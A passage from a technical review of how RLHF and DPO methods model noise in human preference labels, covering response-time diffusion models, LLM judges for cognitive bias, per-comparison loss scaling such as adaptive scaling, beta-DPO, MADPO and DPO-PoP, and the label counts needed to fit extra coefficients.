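$$P e^{-2av} + (1-P)e^{2av} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} = \sigma(2av)$$

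This is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, if the drift v equals the reward gap. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the mean choice is

$$\bar c = 2P - 1 = \tanh(av)$$

The other quantity is X(τ) − vτ, which averages zero. The average evidence at the moment of choice must therefore equal v times the mean decision time t̄. That average is a·tanh(av), so

$$\bar t = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives v/a, while the choice probability gives av. Together they determine both parameters:

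$$v = \sqrt{\frac{\bar c}{\bar t}\cdot\frac12\ln\frac{P}{1-P}}, \qquad a = \sqrt{\frac{\bar t}{\bar c}\cdot\frac12\ln\frac{P}{1-P}}$$

Suppose people choose the better option 75% of the time on each of two queries, but take an average of 1 second to decide the first and 4 seconds to decide the second. Choices alone give βΔ = 1.10 for both. Adding the decision times gives v = 0.52 and a = 1.05 for the first query, and v = 0.26 and a = 2.10 for the second. Under the model, the reward gap is therefore half as large for the slow query, and people were equally accurate on it only because they were twice as cautious. In the softmax rule, β is 2.1 for the fast query and 4.2 for the slow one.

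#### Caution and difficulty

This calculation identifies β(q) by assuming that the drift equals the reward gap. But people may gather evidence more slowly from a dense technical text than from a greeting, even if the reward gap is the same. If the drift is kΔ, where k is how fast a person extracts evidence from the query, then β = 2ak. Response times reveal a, but they can't separate k from Δ.

For example, the greeting and the technical explanations both have a reward gap of 1. Suppose people are equally cautious about both, with a = 1, but k is 1 for the greeting and 0.25 for the explanations. Then β is 2 and 0.5, people are right 88% and 62% of the time, and they take 0.76 and 0.98 seconds on average. From these accuracies and times, the formulas give a barrier of 1 for both queries and drifts of 1 and 0.25. A researcher who reads the drift as the reward gap will conclude that the gap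 is four times as large for the greeting, the same mistake as fitting a global β without response times.

Response times help when β varies because people are more careful with some queries than others. When β varies because some queries are harder to understand, the researcher still needs a separate measure of difficulty.

#### Learning rewards from choices and times

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use decision times to find a person's favourite option quickly. Their system asks questions for a fixed amount of time, then names the best option. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the barrier a is unknown but the same for every query. For each query, the system estimates v/a by dividing the sum of the choices by the sum of the decision times. It then fits the feature weights by ordinary least squares. The unknown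 barrier doesn't change the ranking because it divides every reward by the same number.

Times help most when people almost always choose the same option. A retailer whose customers skip nearly every product learns little from another skip, but a slow skip suggests that the customer was tempted. The following figures compare the information in one answer with and without its decision time, for a single query with a known barrier of 1. They follow from the variance formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, by Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025):

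| Reward gap | Agreement | Mean decision time | Plain answers worth one timed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the diffusion model to each participant, then simulated that participant's answers to new queries. Adding decision times consistently reduced how often the system chose the wrong option. Focusing on close queries worked worse because people take longer to answer them, even though those choices carry more information about the gap between the options.

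The simulated participants followed the diffusion model exactly, so the tests show how useful decision times would be if the model were right, not that real people's times improve the learned reward. The constant barrier is also a limitation because it makes β = 2a a global coefficient. If caution varies, as in the example with decision times of 1 and 4 seconds, the ratio of choices to times falls fourfold, from 0.5 to 0.125, although the drifts differ only by a factor of two.

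The square-root formula for v avoids this error because it doesn't require a constant barrier. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that an estimator based on the formula performed less consistently than the simple ratio. But each simulated participant had a constant barrier, so the error the formula avoids could not occur in their tests. The estimator also needs several answers to each query to estimate P, and most preference datasets don't have them.

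Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss for data with one answer per query. With the barrier fixed at 1, the reward gap r(q) equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. A researcher could predict the mean time t(q) from the query's features and minimise the squared difference between the choice c and r(q)t(q), but any error in the predicted time would then distort the reward. Their loss adds a correction:

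$$\Big(c - \big(T - t(q)\big)\,r_0(q) - r(q)\,t(q)\Big)^2$$

Here T is the time the person actually took, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward gap, such as one from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If r₀ equals r, the two terms containing t(q) cancel and leave c − T r(q), so an error in the predicted time has no effect. If r₀ is approximately right, the remaining error depends on products of small errors, which are smaller still. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

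For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their own method grows only polynomially. In networks trained on embeddings from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples, their loss also recovered the reward more accurately than either the choice-only loss or the uncorrected one. But they used an existing image-scoring model as the true reward and simulated both the choices and the response times with the diffusion model of decision-making, so the data fit the theory by construction, as in the bandit tests.

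#### Reading time and distraction

The response time a system records includes both the time people spend deciding and the time they spend taking in the options, which psychologists call non-decision time. Researchers often treat non-decision time as a constant for pictures, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found that ignoring it made little difference in their simulations, but for text it may depend on what people have to read.

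Suppose labellers spend 30 seconds reading two answers and 1 second deciding, and 75% choose the better one. If a researcher estimates the reading time from the word count and gets 27 seconds, the decision appears to take 4 seconds. This 10% error in reading time halves the inferred reward gap, from 0.52 to 0.26, and doubles β, from 2.1 to 4.2. Sawarni and colleagues show that their loss has only second-order sensitivity to errors in non-decision time, so small errors do little harm, but the error here is not small because it is three times as long as the decision.

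Distraction creates a similar problem. A crowdworker who looks away for ten seconds will seem undecided, and one who clicks at random will seem to have strong preferences unless their answers are inconsistent when questions are repeated. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to filter out inattentive responses, but that would give up the main practical advantage of response times, that they cost almost nothing to collect.

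### A language model that looks for cognitive bias

Expertise, difficulty and response time help predict how reliable an answer will be. Horter and colleagues instead use a language model judge to inspect the answer a labeller gave and estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced it. The coefficient is then β = σ(k(θ − D)), as described earlier.

Horter and colleagues used two datasets of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 usable questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a choice between the correct answer and the answer the bias would produce. For most experiments, they generated three labels favouring the biased answer for every label favouring the correct one.

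The judge for BRU was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking. For CogBias, the judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, which compared the two answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the one listed first. Horter and colleagues trained a reward model on the labels with the resulting coefficients and used reinforcement learning to train a language model against it.

#### Results

On CogBias, as described earlier, the judge's coefficients raised accuracy well above the untrained model's 42.4%, while every fixed β made it collapse. Random coefficients did no better than fixed ones. The judge's coefficients kept their advantage over β = 1 when Horter and colleagues changed the proportion of biased labels:

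| Biased labels per correct label | β = 1 | β from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 46% to 60%. The training had no significant effect on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of whether models repeat human falsehoods. On BRU, the judge's coefficients gave 49% accuracy, compared with about 10% for fixed coefficients. The improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant, however, because the test had only 21 questions.

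#### A filter for labels

The method works more like a filter that removes suspect labels than a model of how people choose, because β depends on the chosen answer and the probabilities of the two choices therefore need not add up to 100%. Nearly every label counts either almost fully or hardly at all, because β falls steeply as D passes θ. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues set k to 30 and θ to 0.4, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. For BRU, they set k to 100, which makes the change even more abrupt.

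If the filter were perfectly sharp, the judge would have to be quite accurate to overcome a biased majority. Suppose each question about some bias has three biased labels and one correct one, and the judge identifies the biased answer on a fraction p of these questions. The filter then keeps the one correct label on each question the judge gets right and the three biased labels on each question it gets wrong. Correct labels outnumber biased ones only if p > 3(1 − p), which requires an accuracy above 75%. With five biased labels for each correct one, the judge needs an accuracy above 83%.

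The results roughly fit this calculation. The CogBias judge was 82% accurate overall, but its accuracy varied widely between biases. It was less than 80% accurate on every bias where training brought almost no improvement. The BRU judge was 98% accurate overall and above 93% for each of the eight biases.

Horter and colleagues argue that the method still works with much less accurate judges. They added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, and found that the average benefit to β when the judge was right still exceeded the average damage when it was wrong. But they only recalculated the coefficients and did not retrain the models. With three biased labels for every correct one, a small average benefit wouldn't be enough for the correct labels to outweigh the biased ones.

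The sharp filter also makes it unclear what the human labels contribute. Each question has one correct and one biased answer, and the training data contain labels favoring each. The filter removes the labels that the judge considers biased, so the remaining ones mostly agree with the judge, whichever answer the majority chose. Training on the judge's own preferences might therefore work about as well. Horter and colleagues compare their method with fixed and random coefficients, but not with that alternative.

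The judge also had some help from known answers, including 20 annotated examples for each CogBias bias. Horter and colleagues report choosing k and θ by how well the resulting model separated correct from biased preferences on validation data. The labels were simulated, so the experiments don't show how often a judge would mistake a real person's unusual but sincere preference for a bias.

#### Scoring the question alone

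Horter and colleagues criticise methods like that of Singhal and colleagues for basing β on the question alone, which discounts even the people who avoid its trap. In an appendix, they test a formula with an additional score D_s, the probability that the question is one where bias is likely:

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,D_s\,(\theta-D)\big)$$

On BRU, the formula with both scores gave 50.2% accuracy, and using only the answer's score gave 54.6%. Replacing every answer's score with the overall average, so that only the question's score varied, reduced accuracy to 9.4%, about the same as the 9.9% for a fixed β of 1.

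That collapse is weak evidence about difficulty-based coefficients in general, because three quarters of the labels were wrong and no positive coefficient that is the same for both answers can reverse a majority. The question's score might still be useful where most people are right but unreliable. The formula also uses the score oddly. If D_s is zero, meaning that the question is very unlikely to cause bias, β is 0.5 rather than close to 1. A fairer test would use labels that are noisy but mostly correct, and a formula in which β falls as D_s rises.

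#### The charge of paternalism

Letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences could be paternalistic. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but say their method reinterprets preferences only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may save people effort, but developers shouldn't unthinkingly pass them on to a language model whose advice people may then accept with little question.

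The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where the popular answer breaks a rule of probability and most people would probably withdraw it after an explanation. It is less convincing where the supposed error depends on the person's aims. Someone who finishes a failing project may be committing the sunk cost fallacy, or may care about keeping a promise. The formula for β doesn't distinguish between these cases, so only the judge, or the developer's choice of which questions to give it, can prevent a sincere preference from being overruled. A direct check would be to explain the suspected bias to some labellers and ask them to reconsider. If they stand by their original choice, a low β would discard a preference they hold.

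## Training losses that scale each comparison separately

Some researchers give each comparison its own treatment in the training loss without claiming to model human error. They want a better reward function or language model, and they judge the loss by how well it performs. Most of these losses fit one form:

$$L = -v\,\log\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta - c}{s}\right)$$

Here Δ is the current estimate of the reward gap in favour of the chosen option. The scale s, which is the inverse of β, changes the gap that a given level of agreement implies, while the weight v only changes how much the comparison counts. The margin c is the lead that the chosen option should have. With c = 1, a comparison increases a gap of 1 as strongly as an ordinary comparison increases a gap of 0, so training pushes the two rewards further apart.

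The methods disagree most about hard pairs, meaning those with a small estimated gap. Some make the gap smaller still, and others enlarge it.

### Adaptive Preference Scaling

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue that the ordinary loss is too rigid because it converts log-odds into reward at the same rate for every pair. They derive a more flexible loss from distributionally robust optimisation, a technique that trains a model against the worst case in a permitted set of distributions. For a single comparison, the worst case is

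$$\max_{p}\; \big[-p\,\Delta - \tau_0\,\mathrm{KL}(p)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p)\le\rho_0$$

where p is a probability placed on the loss −Δ, with the rest on a loss of zero, and KL(p) measures how far p is from one half. Without the constraint and with τ₀ = 1, the maximum is −log σ(Δ) − ln 2, which is the ordinary loss apart from a constant. The constraint brings in a Lagrange multiplier. Adding it to τ₀ gives a scale τ for the comparison, and solving for p leaves

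$$\min_{\tau_0\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}}\Big[-\tau\log\sigma(\Delta/\tau)+\rho\,\tau\Big], \qquad \rho=\rho_0-\ln 2$$

Hong and colleagues cap the scale τ at τ_max to keep it finite. τ divides the gap and multiplies the loss, so it acts as both a scale and a weight. At each training step, the algorithm starts τ at 1, improves it with a few steps of Newton's method, and then updates the reward function.

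Hong and colleagues prove what this loss does when a share p of people favour one option. Let H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), the entropy of the answers, which is highest when people split evenly. If H(p) is above −ρ, the best τ is the lower limit. If H(p) is below −ρ, the best τ is the upper limit. The implied gap is then τ ln(p/(1−p)). With ρ = −0.5 and limits of 0.1 and 5, the switch comes at about 80% agreement:

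| Agreement | Gap, ordinary loss | Gap, adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 8.67 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 14.72 |

A variant with a quadratic penalty on τ makes the change gradual and doesn't need the upper limit.

Hong and colleagues use the scale τ to train the reward function and then discard it. They don't intend it as a model of human error, and it would be a strange one. An ambiguous pair gets τ = 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10, and a clear pair gets β = 0.2, which would imply that people are most reliable on the questions that divide them. Hong and colleagues note that their scale works in the opposite direction to the temperatures used to calibrate classifiers.

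The scale τ also adds no information about the comparison beyond the current reward gap Δ. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives H(σ(Δ/τ)) = −ρ. The left side depends only on Δ/τ, so when τ is between its limits, its best value is a fixed multiple of |Δ|, about 0.72|Δ| at ρ = −0.5. Hong and colleagues found that the learned scales rose with the true reward difference in a simulated robot task, and with labellers' confidence scores in a summarisation dataset. This shows that the fitted reward gaps followed the strength of preferences, but it isn't separate evidence that the method can detect ambiguous labels.

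Adaptive scaling raised the best scores on three simulated robot tasks, where labels were generated from the true reward, from 2,724 to 2,875, from 2,918 to 3,177 and from 1,325 to 1,692. The reward functions predicted preferences about as accurately as before, so the improvement must have come from the sizes of the rewards. The method also made it safer to choose a reward function by its accuracy alone. On Hopper, the task where choosing this way was hardest, the score was 1,135 with adaptive scaling and 745 without.

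They also applied the loss to DPO. Another language model judged the dialogue comparisons, in which the quadratic variant won 56.0% against the model it started from and ordinary DPO won 53.4%. The difference is small for a method with extra settings to tune, and they searched carefully for a good value of ρ.

### β-DPO and its batch-level coefficient

A higher DPO penalty coefficient keeps the language model closer to the reference model. For example, a reward gap of 1 requires a log-ratio difference of 10 when β_DPO = 0.1, but only 5 when β_DPO = 0.2.

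β-DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, varies this coefficient during training. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, explains the reasoning: easy pairs need a high coefficient to prevent overfitting, while hard pairs need a low one so that the model learns the subtle difference. β-DPO sets the coefficient for a whole batch of comparisons:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_{\text{DPO}}\big(1 + m(\bar h - h_0)\big)$$

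Here h̄ is the batch's average log-ratio difference in favour of the chosen responses, h₀ is a threshold, and m sets how strongly the coefficient changes with h̄. β-DPO also randomly filters pairs out of each batch, and is most likely to keep those whose log-ratio difference is near h₀.

Rho makes three criticisms. First, a batch usually mixes easy and hard pairs, so one coefficient is a compromise between them. Second, the filter may throw away useful comparisons. Third, the coefficient can become negative, which makes training favour the rejected responses. For example, with β_DPO = 0.1, m = 0.5 and h₀ = 0, a batch with an average of −3 gets a coefficient of −0.05.

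Khorasani and colleagues set a small positive minimum in their own version of β-DPO to avoid negative values, but its results were still erratic. Against ordinary DPO, it won 58% of comparisons on HelpSteer2 with a 1-billion-parameter model, but 9% on HelpSteer3 with an 8-billion-parameter model, where its answers were more than twice as long. In Rho's tests, β-DPO was the strongest competitor. The method's performance seems to depend heavily on the data and settings, so a poor result in one reimplementation is weak evidence of how well it can do when properly tuned.

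### MADPO

Rho's alternative, Margin-Adaptive DPO (MADPO), sets a weight for each comparison. It first trains an ordinary reward model on the same preferences. Let g be that model's reward gap in favour of the chosen response. A coefficient c(|g|) then falls from a maximum above 1 for small gaps to a minimum below 1 for large ones, passing through 1 at a threshold T. The weight on the comparison's DPO loss is

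$$v = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(c(|g|)\,g\big)\,/\,\sigma(g) & \text{if } g>-T\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the reward model scores one response in a hard pair 0.5 higher than the other, so that 62% of labels should favour it, and c is 3 at that gap. Labels that favour the higher-scored response get a weight of 1.31, and labels that favour the other get 0.48. The higher-scored response then has 82% of the total label weight, so the language model learns a gap of 1.5 instead of 0.5. In general, the weights multiply the reward gap of a hard pair by c.

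For easy pairs, the weights lower the target much less than c suggests. Suppose the reward gap is 4 and c is 0.2, which would give a target of 0.8. Under the upper formula, a label that contradicts the reward model by 4 would get a weight of about 17, and larger contradictions would get larger weights. Rho sets the weight to 1 in such cases to keep training stable. Without those large weights, the target is about 3.65 instead of 0.8. If the labels follow the reward model's probabilities, this rule never lowers an easy pair's target by more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

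The results are consistent with that calculation. Rho trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and MADPO beat DPO, β-DPO and another variant of DPO at every level of randomness in the generated text. Its lead over β-DPO was about 5 percentage points at standard settings and 11.3 points when the text was generated very randomly. Strengthening hard pairs produced most of the improvement, while weakening easy pairs mattered mainly when the model always chose its most likely next word. Rho warns that a high maximum for c risks overfitting to noise in the hard examples.

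### Margins from preferences over preferences

The strength of a preference can also come from labellers. Ratings are one source, but people use rating scales differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing a labeller two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

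$$r(A)-r(B) > r(C)-r(D)$$

Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}}-\operatorname{clip}(\Delta_{\text{weak}})\big)$$

Training treats the margin as a constant because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The clip function keeps the margin between 0 and 10. A slowly updated copy of the language model computes the margin, because margins that change quickly make training unstable.

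Such answers could rank reward gaps by size, which choices alone cannot do when β varies freely. This requires labellers to compare how much better one response is, rather than how obvious the difference looks.

Chittepu and colleagues tested two ways of pairing comparisons. Random sampling pairs them at random and trains on the stronger preference in each pair. It therefore trains on a preference at the 90th percentile of strength about nine times as often as one at the 10th percentile, which gives weak preferences less weight as well as smaller margins. Iterative sampling uses every preference as the stronger one equally often.

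They built the labels from the scores in the UltraFeedback dataset and trained a model with 3 billion parameters. They measured how often each trained model ranked test pairs correctly, how often a large reward model preferred its answers to those of ordinary DPO, and how often it beat a reference model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of written instructions, after adjustment for length:

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval |
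|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| DPO with score differences as margins | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Iterative sampling ranked far more pairs correctly than random sampling but produced worse answers. It got more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones, and Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noise in the weak ones.

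No human compared preferences in these tests. When GPT-4.1-mini compared them for a set built from 5,000 comparisons, random sampling had a 62.2% win rate against DPO, while DPO with score differences as margins had 56.9%. The AlpacaEval difference, 11.1% against 10.4%, was within the margin of error. Mistakes in the strength labels did little harm when they fell mostly on preferences of similar strength. The win rate stayed between 56% and 59% as Chittepu and colleagues made such mistakes more common.

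### Margins and a learned scale together

Khorasani and colleagues combine margins with their noise scale for each prompt in a method called uncertainty-normalised margin DPO (UNM-DPO). The margin c, which equals the annotators' strength rating of 1, 2 or 3, can enter the score in two places:

$$\text{advantage-only: } \frac{\Delta}{s}-c \qquad\qquad \text{whole-residual: } \frac{\Delta-c}{s}$$

Suppose c is 2. In the advantage-only version, the score is positive once the gap exceeds 2s. That threshold is 1 for a prompt with s = ½ and 4 for a prompt with s = 2, so a noisier prompt requires a larger gap. In the whole-residual version, the required gap is 2 for both prompts, and the scale determines how strongly training pushes the gap towards 2. When the gap equals the margin, the strength of this push is 1/(2s), which is 1 at s = ½ and 0.25 at s = 2.

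#### Fitting the scale

A language model trained on a comparison may have memorised the label, which makes its estimated gap a poor guide to difficulty. Khorasani and colleagues therefore split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups with s = 1. Each pilot estimates the gaps for the group left out of its training. For the 1-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, this gave 35,945 gaps.

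They pool the gaps and fit the scale network described earlier by minimising the whole-residual loss, with the same penalty, limits of ½ and 2, and fixed geometric mean. They then freeze the network and use it only while training the final model.

The average must be fixed because a larger scale can lower the loss for almost every prompt. An earlier version learned the scale and the language model together without this requirement, and the scales clustered near the upper limit, with an average of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 0.015. Most estimated gaps fell short of their margins, and dividing a shortfall by a larger number makes it smaller.

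The same mechanism makes the fitted scale hard to interpret. The loss favours a smaller scale for a prompt when the pilot's gap exceeds the margin, and a larger one when the gap falls short. A gap can fall short because the labels are noisy or because the pilot hasn't learned to judge that kind of prompt. A strong rating can also raise the scale, because if two comparisons have the same estimated gap, the one that annotators rated more strongly has the bigger shortfall. Yet strong ratings go with higher agreement between annotators.

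#### What the learned scale adds

The most successful version uses the whole-residual score and divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length. Comparing it with an otherwise identical version in which s is always 1 is the fairest test of the learned scale. The following figures are for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3. The first two columns give win rates against DPO on separate sets of prompts, as judged by a reward model. AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, using GPT-4.1 as the judge and adjusting for length. SimPO is an earlier method with length normalisation and a constant margin but no reference model.

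| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 16.4% |
| SimPO | 61.0% | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| Margins, s = 1 | 58.1% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Margins, learned scale (advantage-only) | 54.5% | 53.3% | 15.8% |
| Margins, learned scale (whole-residual) | 59.4% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Margins and length normalisation, s = 1 | 62.0% | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Margins, length normalisation and learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

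With length normalisation, the learned scale added 6.0, 8.7 and 3.8 points. When Khorasani and colleagues compared the two length-normalised models directly on the 800 prompts, the one with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). Margins and length normalisation therefore don't explain the whole improvement over DPO.

Without length normalisation, the learned scale made little difference. The whole-residual version was about one point better than fixed margins on both sets of prompts, and the advantage-only version was worse. The learned scale helped the 1-billion-parameter model more. On the 800 prompts, that model's win rate rose from 50.6% with fixed margins to 55.9% and 56.9% with the two versions of the learned scale.

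The main comparison also uses only one training run for each model. Its confidence interval accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, which could be several points. The learned scale also takes a lot of compute. The five 8-billion-parameter pilots took 1,133 training updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model.

Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the scale measures human noise. Khorasani and colleagues also trained the network to predict the spread of annotators' ratings. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the actual spread on held-out prompts (0.015), yet the 1-billion-parameter model trained with those scales still had a win rate of 54% to 56% against DPO. Unequal scales may help for reasons unrelated to annotators. For example, even if s has a geometric mean of 1, the average of 1/s can reach 1.25, so a learned scale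 can strengthen training overall. Shuffling the fitted scales between prompts would test this, because it would keep their distribution but break any link to the prompts' difficulty.

### Unreliable labels and unlearned examples

Adaptive Preference Scaling and MADPO change the reward gap for a hard pair in opposite directions. At 62% agreement, the ordinary loss implies a gap of about 0.5. With the settings used above, Adaptive Preference Scaling shrinks it to 0.05 and MADPO raises it to 1.5.

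If a pair is hard because its label is unreliable, a stronger signal teaches the model to reproduce mistakes, so a small gap is safer. A stronger signal is better when the label is right but the model hasn't learned the pair yet, because shrinking the gap would discard information the model needs. The iterative version of DPO-PoP illustrates the danger of training too hard on weak preferences, while MADPO's results suggest that strengthening the signal on hard pairs can help. The experiments used different data, and neither separated hard pairs by cause.

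Both methods measure difficulty by the estimated gap, which can be small for either reason. Their effect on a single label also differs from what the general descriptions suggest. The following figures are pulls towards the recorded choice, assuming that MADPO's language model and reward model currently have the same gap:

| Current gap in favour of the recorded choice | Ordinary loss | Adaptive scaling | MADPO |
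|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Adaptive scaling increases the influence of a label that mildly contradicts the current estimate, whether the label is a mistake or a useful correction. The method shrinks the gap only if the model is trained on enough opposing labels for similar pairs. It offers little protection against a wrong label when each pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to fit every label separately.

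MADPO amplifies the reward model's ranking of a pair rather than the label. This helps when the reward model ranks the pair correctly and the language model hasn't learned it. But if the reward model hasn't learned the pair either and ranks it wrong by a small margin, a correct label gets less than half its usual weight.

Unreliable labels sometimes call for a larger gap. For the technical explanations in the earlier example, the ordinary loss infers a gap of 0.5 from 62% agreement, although the true gap is 1. Adaptive scaling makes the error worse by shrinking the inferred gap, while MADPO would be exactly right if c were 2. But 62% agreement could also come from a gap of 0.25 and a β of 2, when people are reliable and the options are nearly equal in value. In that case, shrinking the inferred gap moves it in the right direction.

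A developer can find out which case is more common by collecting new labels for a sample of hard pairs, preferably from careful labellers who have time to check the answers. If the new labels mostly match the old ones, the model has more to learn from these pairs, so a stronger signal makes sense. If the careful labellers agree with each other but often contradict the old labels, the old labels are unreliable, and replacing them is better than scaling their effect up or down. If the careful labellers also split evenly, and the same people change their answers when asked again, the options are probably close in value and a small reward gap is correct.

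## Overfitting and the choice of how much noise to model

A detailed noise model fits the training labels at least as well as any simpler model it contains as a special case. It may still predict new labels worse, because its extra parameters must be estimated from the same labels as the reward.

### One label and one coefficient per query

Suppose every query has one label and a β of its own. Let Δ be the estimated reward gap in favour of the recorded choice, so that the label has probability σ(βΔ). If Δ is positive, this probability approaches 1 as β goes to infinity. If Δ is negative, the best β is zero, which gives a probability of one half. With the best β for every query, the total loss is

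$$L = \ln 2 \times (\text{number of pairs the reward function misranks})$$

where ties count as misranked. The sizes of the gaps have dropped out. A reward function that puts the chosen option ahead by 0.001 scores as well as one that puts it ahead by 10. With unlimited data, free coefficients at least left the majority's ranking of the options. With one label per query, the best score goes to the ranking that agrees with the most individual labels, mistakes included.

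Training also stalls, because the gradient from a comparison with respect to the reward difference Δ is β(1 − σ(βΔ)), which is zero at both extremes of β. If the reward function ranks a pair as the label does, the model already predicts the label with certainty. If it ranks the pair the other way, β is zero and the label has no influence. Training therefore cannot correct the ranking it starts from.

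A flip rate ε fitted freely to each label is worse than a free β. With s = σ(Δ), the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s). This is linear in ε, so the best fit is ε = 0 if the reward function agrees with the label and ε = 1 if it doesn't, and either way the probability becomes σ(|Δ|). Multiplying all the rewards by a large number then brings the probability of every label close to 1, whatever the ranking, as long as there are no ties. Keeping ε below one half prevents this, but a misranked label then adds at most ln 2 to the loss, as it does with a free β.

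Practical methods tie the parameters of different queries together through features. But a large neural network that can recognise each training query comes close to fitting a separate parameter to each one.

### How many labels a coefficient needs

Even with several labels per query, a separate coefficient is expensive. Suppose the researcher already knows the gap Δ and wants to estimate log β. Write u = βΔ and p = σ(u). One answer carries information p(1 − p) about u, and a small change in log β changes u by u times as much, so the information about log β is u²p(1 − p). The standard error from n answers is therefore about

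$$\text{SE}(\log\beta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,u^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

At u = 1, p is 73% and the information per answer is 0.197. For a standard error of 0.25, which means knowing β to within a factor of about 1.3, n has to be 16/0.197, or about 81. The number depends heavily on how clear the choice is:

| βΔ | Agreement | Labels for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1,616 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 272 |
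| 1 | 73% | 81 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 36 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 96 |

Close calls provide very little information about β because people choose almost at random regardless of whether β is high or low. Very clear choices also provide little information because mistakes are rare.

With only a few labels, the estimate of β is often infinite or zero. At βΔ = 1 and five labels, there is a 21% chance that all five favour the better option, which makes the best-fitting β infinite, and a 12% chance that most favour the worse option, which makes it zero.

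Even with 81 labels per query, estimates of β vary a lot from sampling error alone. If 20 queries have exactly the same β and each estimate has a standard error of 0.25, the highest estimate will typically be about two and a half times the lowest. That is as large as the real difference in the rectangle experiment.

### When a split between groups pays

Fitting one coefficient per group of queries takes far fewer parameters than fitting one per query. Suppose half of the queries have β = 1.5, the other half have β = 0.5, and the reward gap between the two options is always 1. People choose the better option 82% of the time in the first group and 62% of the time in the second. A global coefficient can only fit the average, 72%, with β = 0.94.

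The average loss per label is the entropy of the answers when the model predicts the right percentage. For the global model it is the entropy at 72%, or 0.593 nats (the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). For the split model it is the average of the entropies at 82% and 62%:

$$0.593 - \frac{0.475 + 0.663}{2} \approx 0.024$$

Modelling the split therefore gains about 0.024 nats per label, if the researcher knows both coefficients exactly.

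Estimating an extra coefficient has a cost. Near the best value of β, an error in the estimate raises the loss on a new label by about ½I(β̂ − β)², where I is the information per label. With n labels, (β̂ − β)² averages about 1/(nI). Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{I}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{nI} = \frac{1}{2n}$$

The Fisher information cancels, so each extra parameter raises the expected loss on new data by about 1/(2n), whatever the parameter describes. Fitting the parameter to noise also lowers the training loss by about 1/(2n). A comparison based only on training loss should therefore require an improvement of 1/n per parameter, which is the rule in Akaike's information criterion.

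Setting 1/(2n) equal to 0.024 gives n ≈ 21. The split pays, on average, from about 21 labels in total across both groups.

That figure is low because the two coefficients differ threefold and the gap is large. For smaller differences, the gain is about ½p(1 − p)Δ² times the variance of β. If the coefficients are 1.1 and 0.9, the split is worthwhile only with about 510 labels or more. With the original coefficients but a gap of 0.2, the threshold is about 400 labels.

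The calculation also assumes that a feature shows which group a query belongs to. Without such a feature, the researcher would have to give each query its own coefficient and, by the same arithmetic, collect about 21 labels per query. For 10,000 queries, that is 210,000 labels instead of 21.

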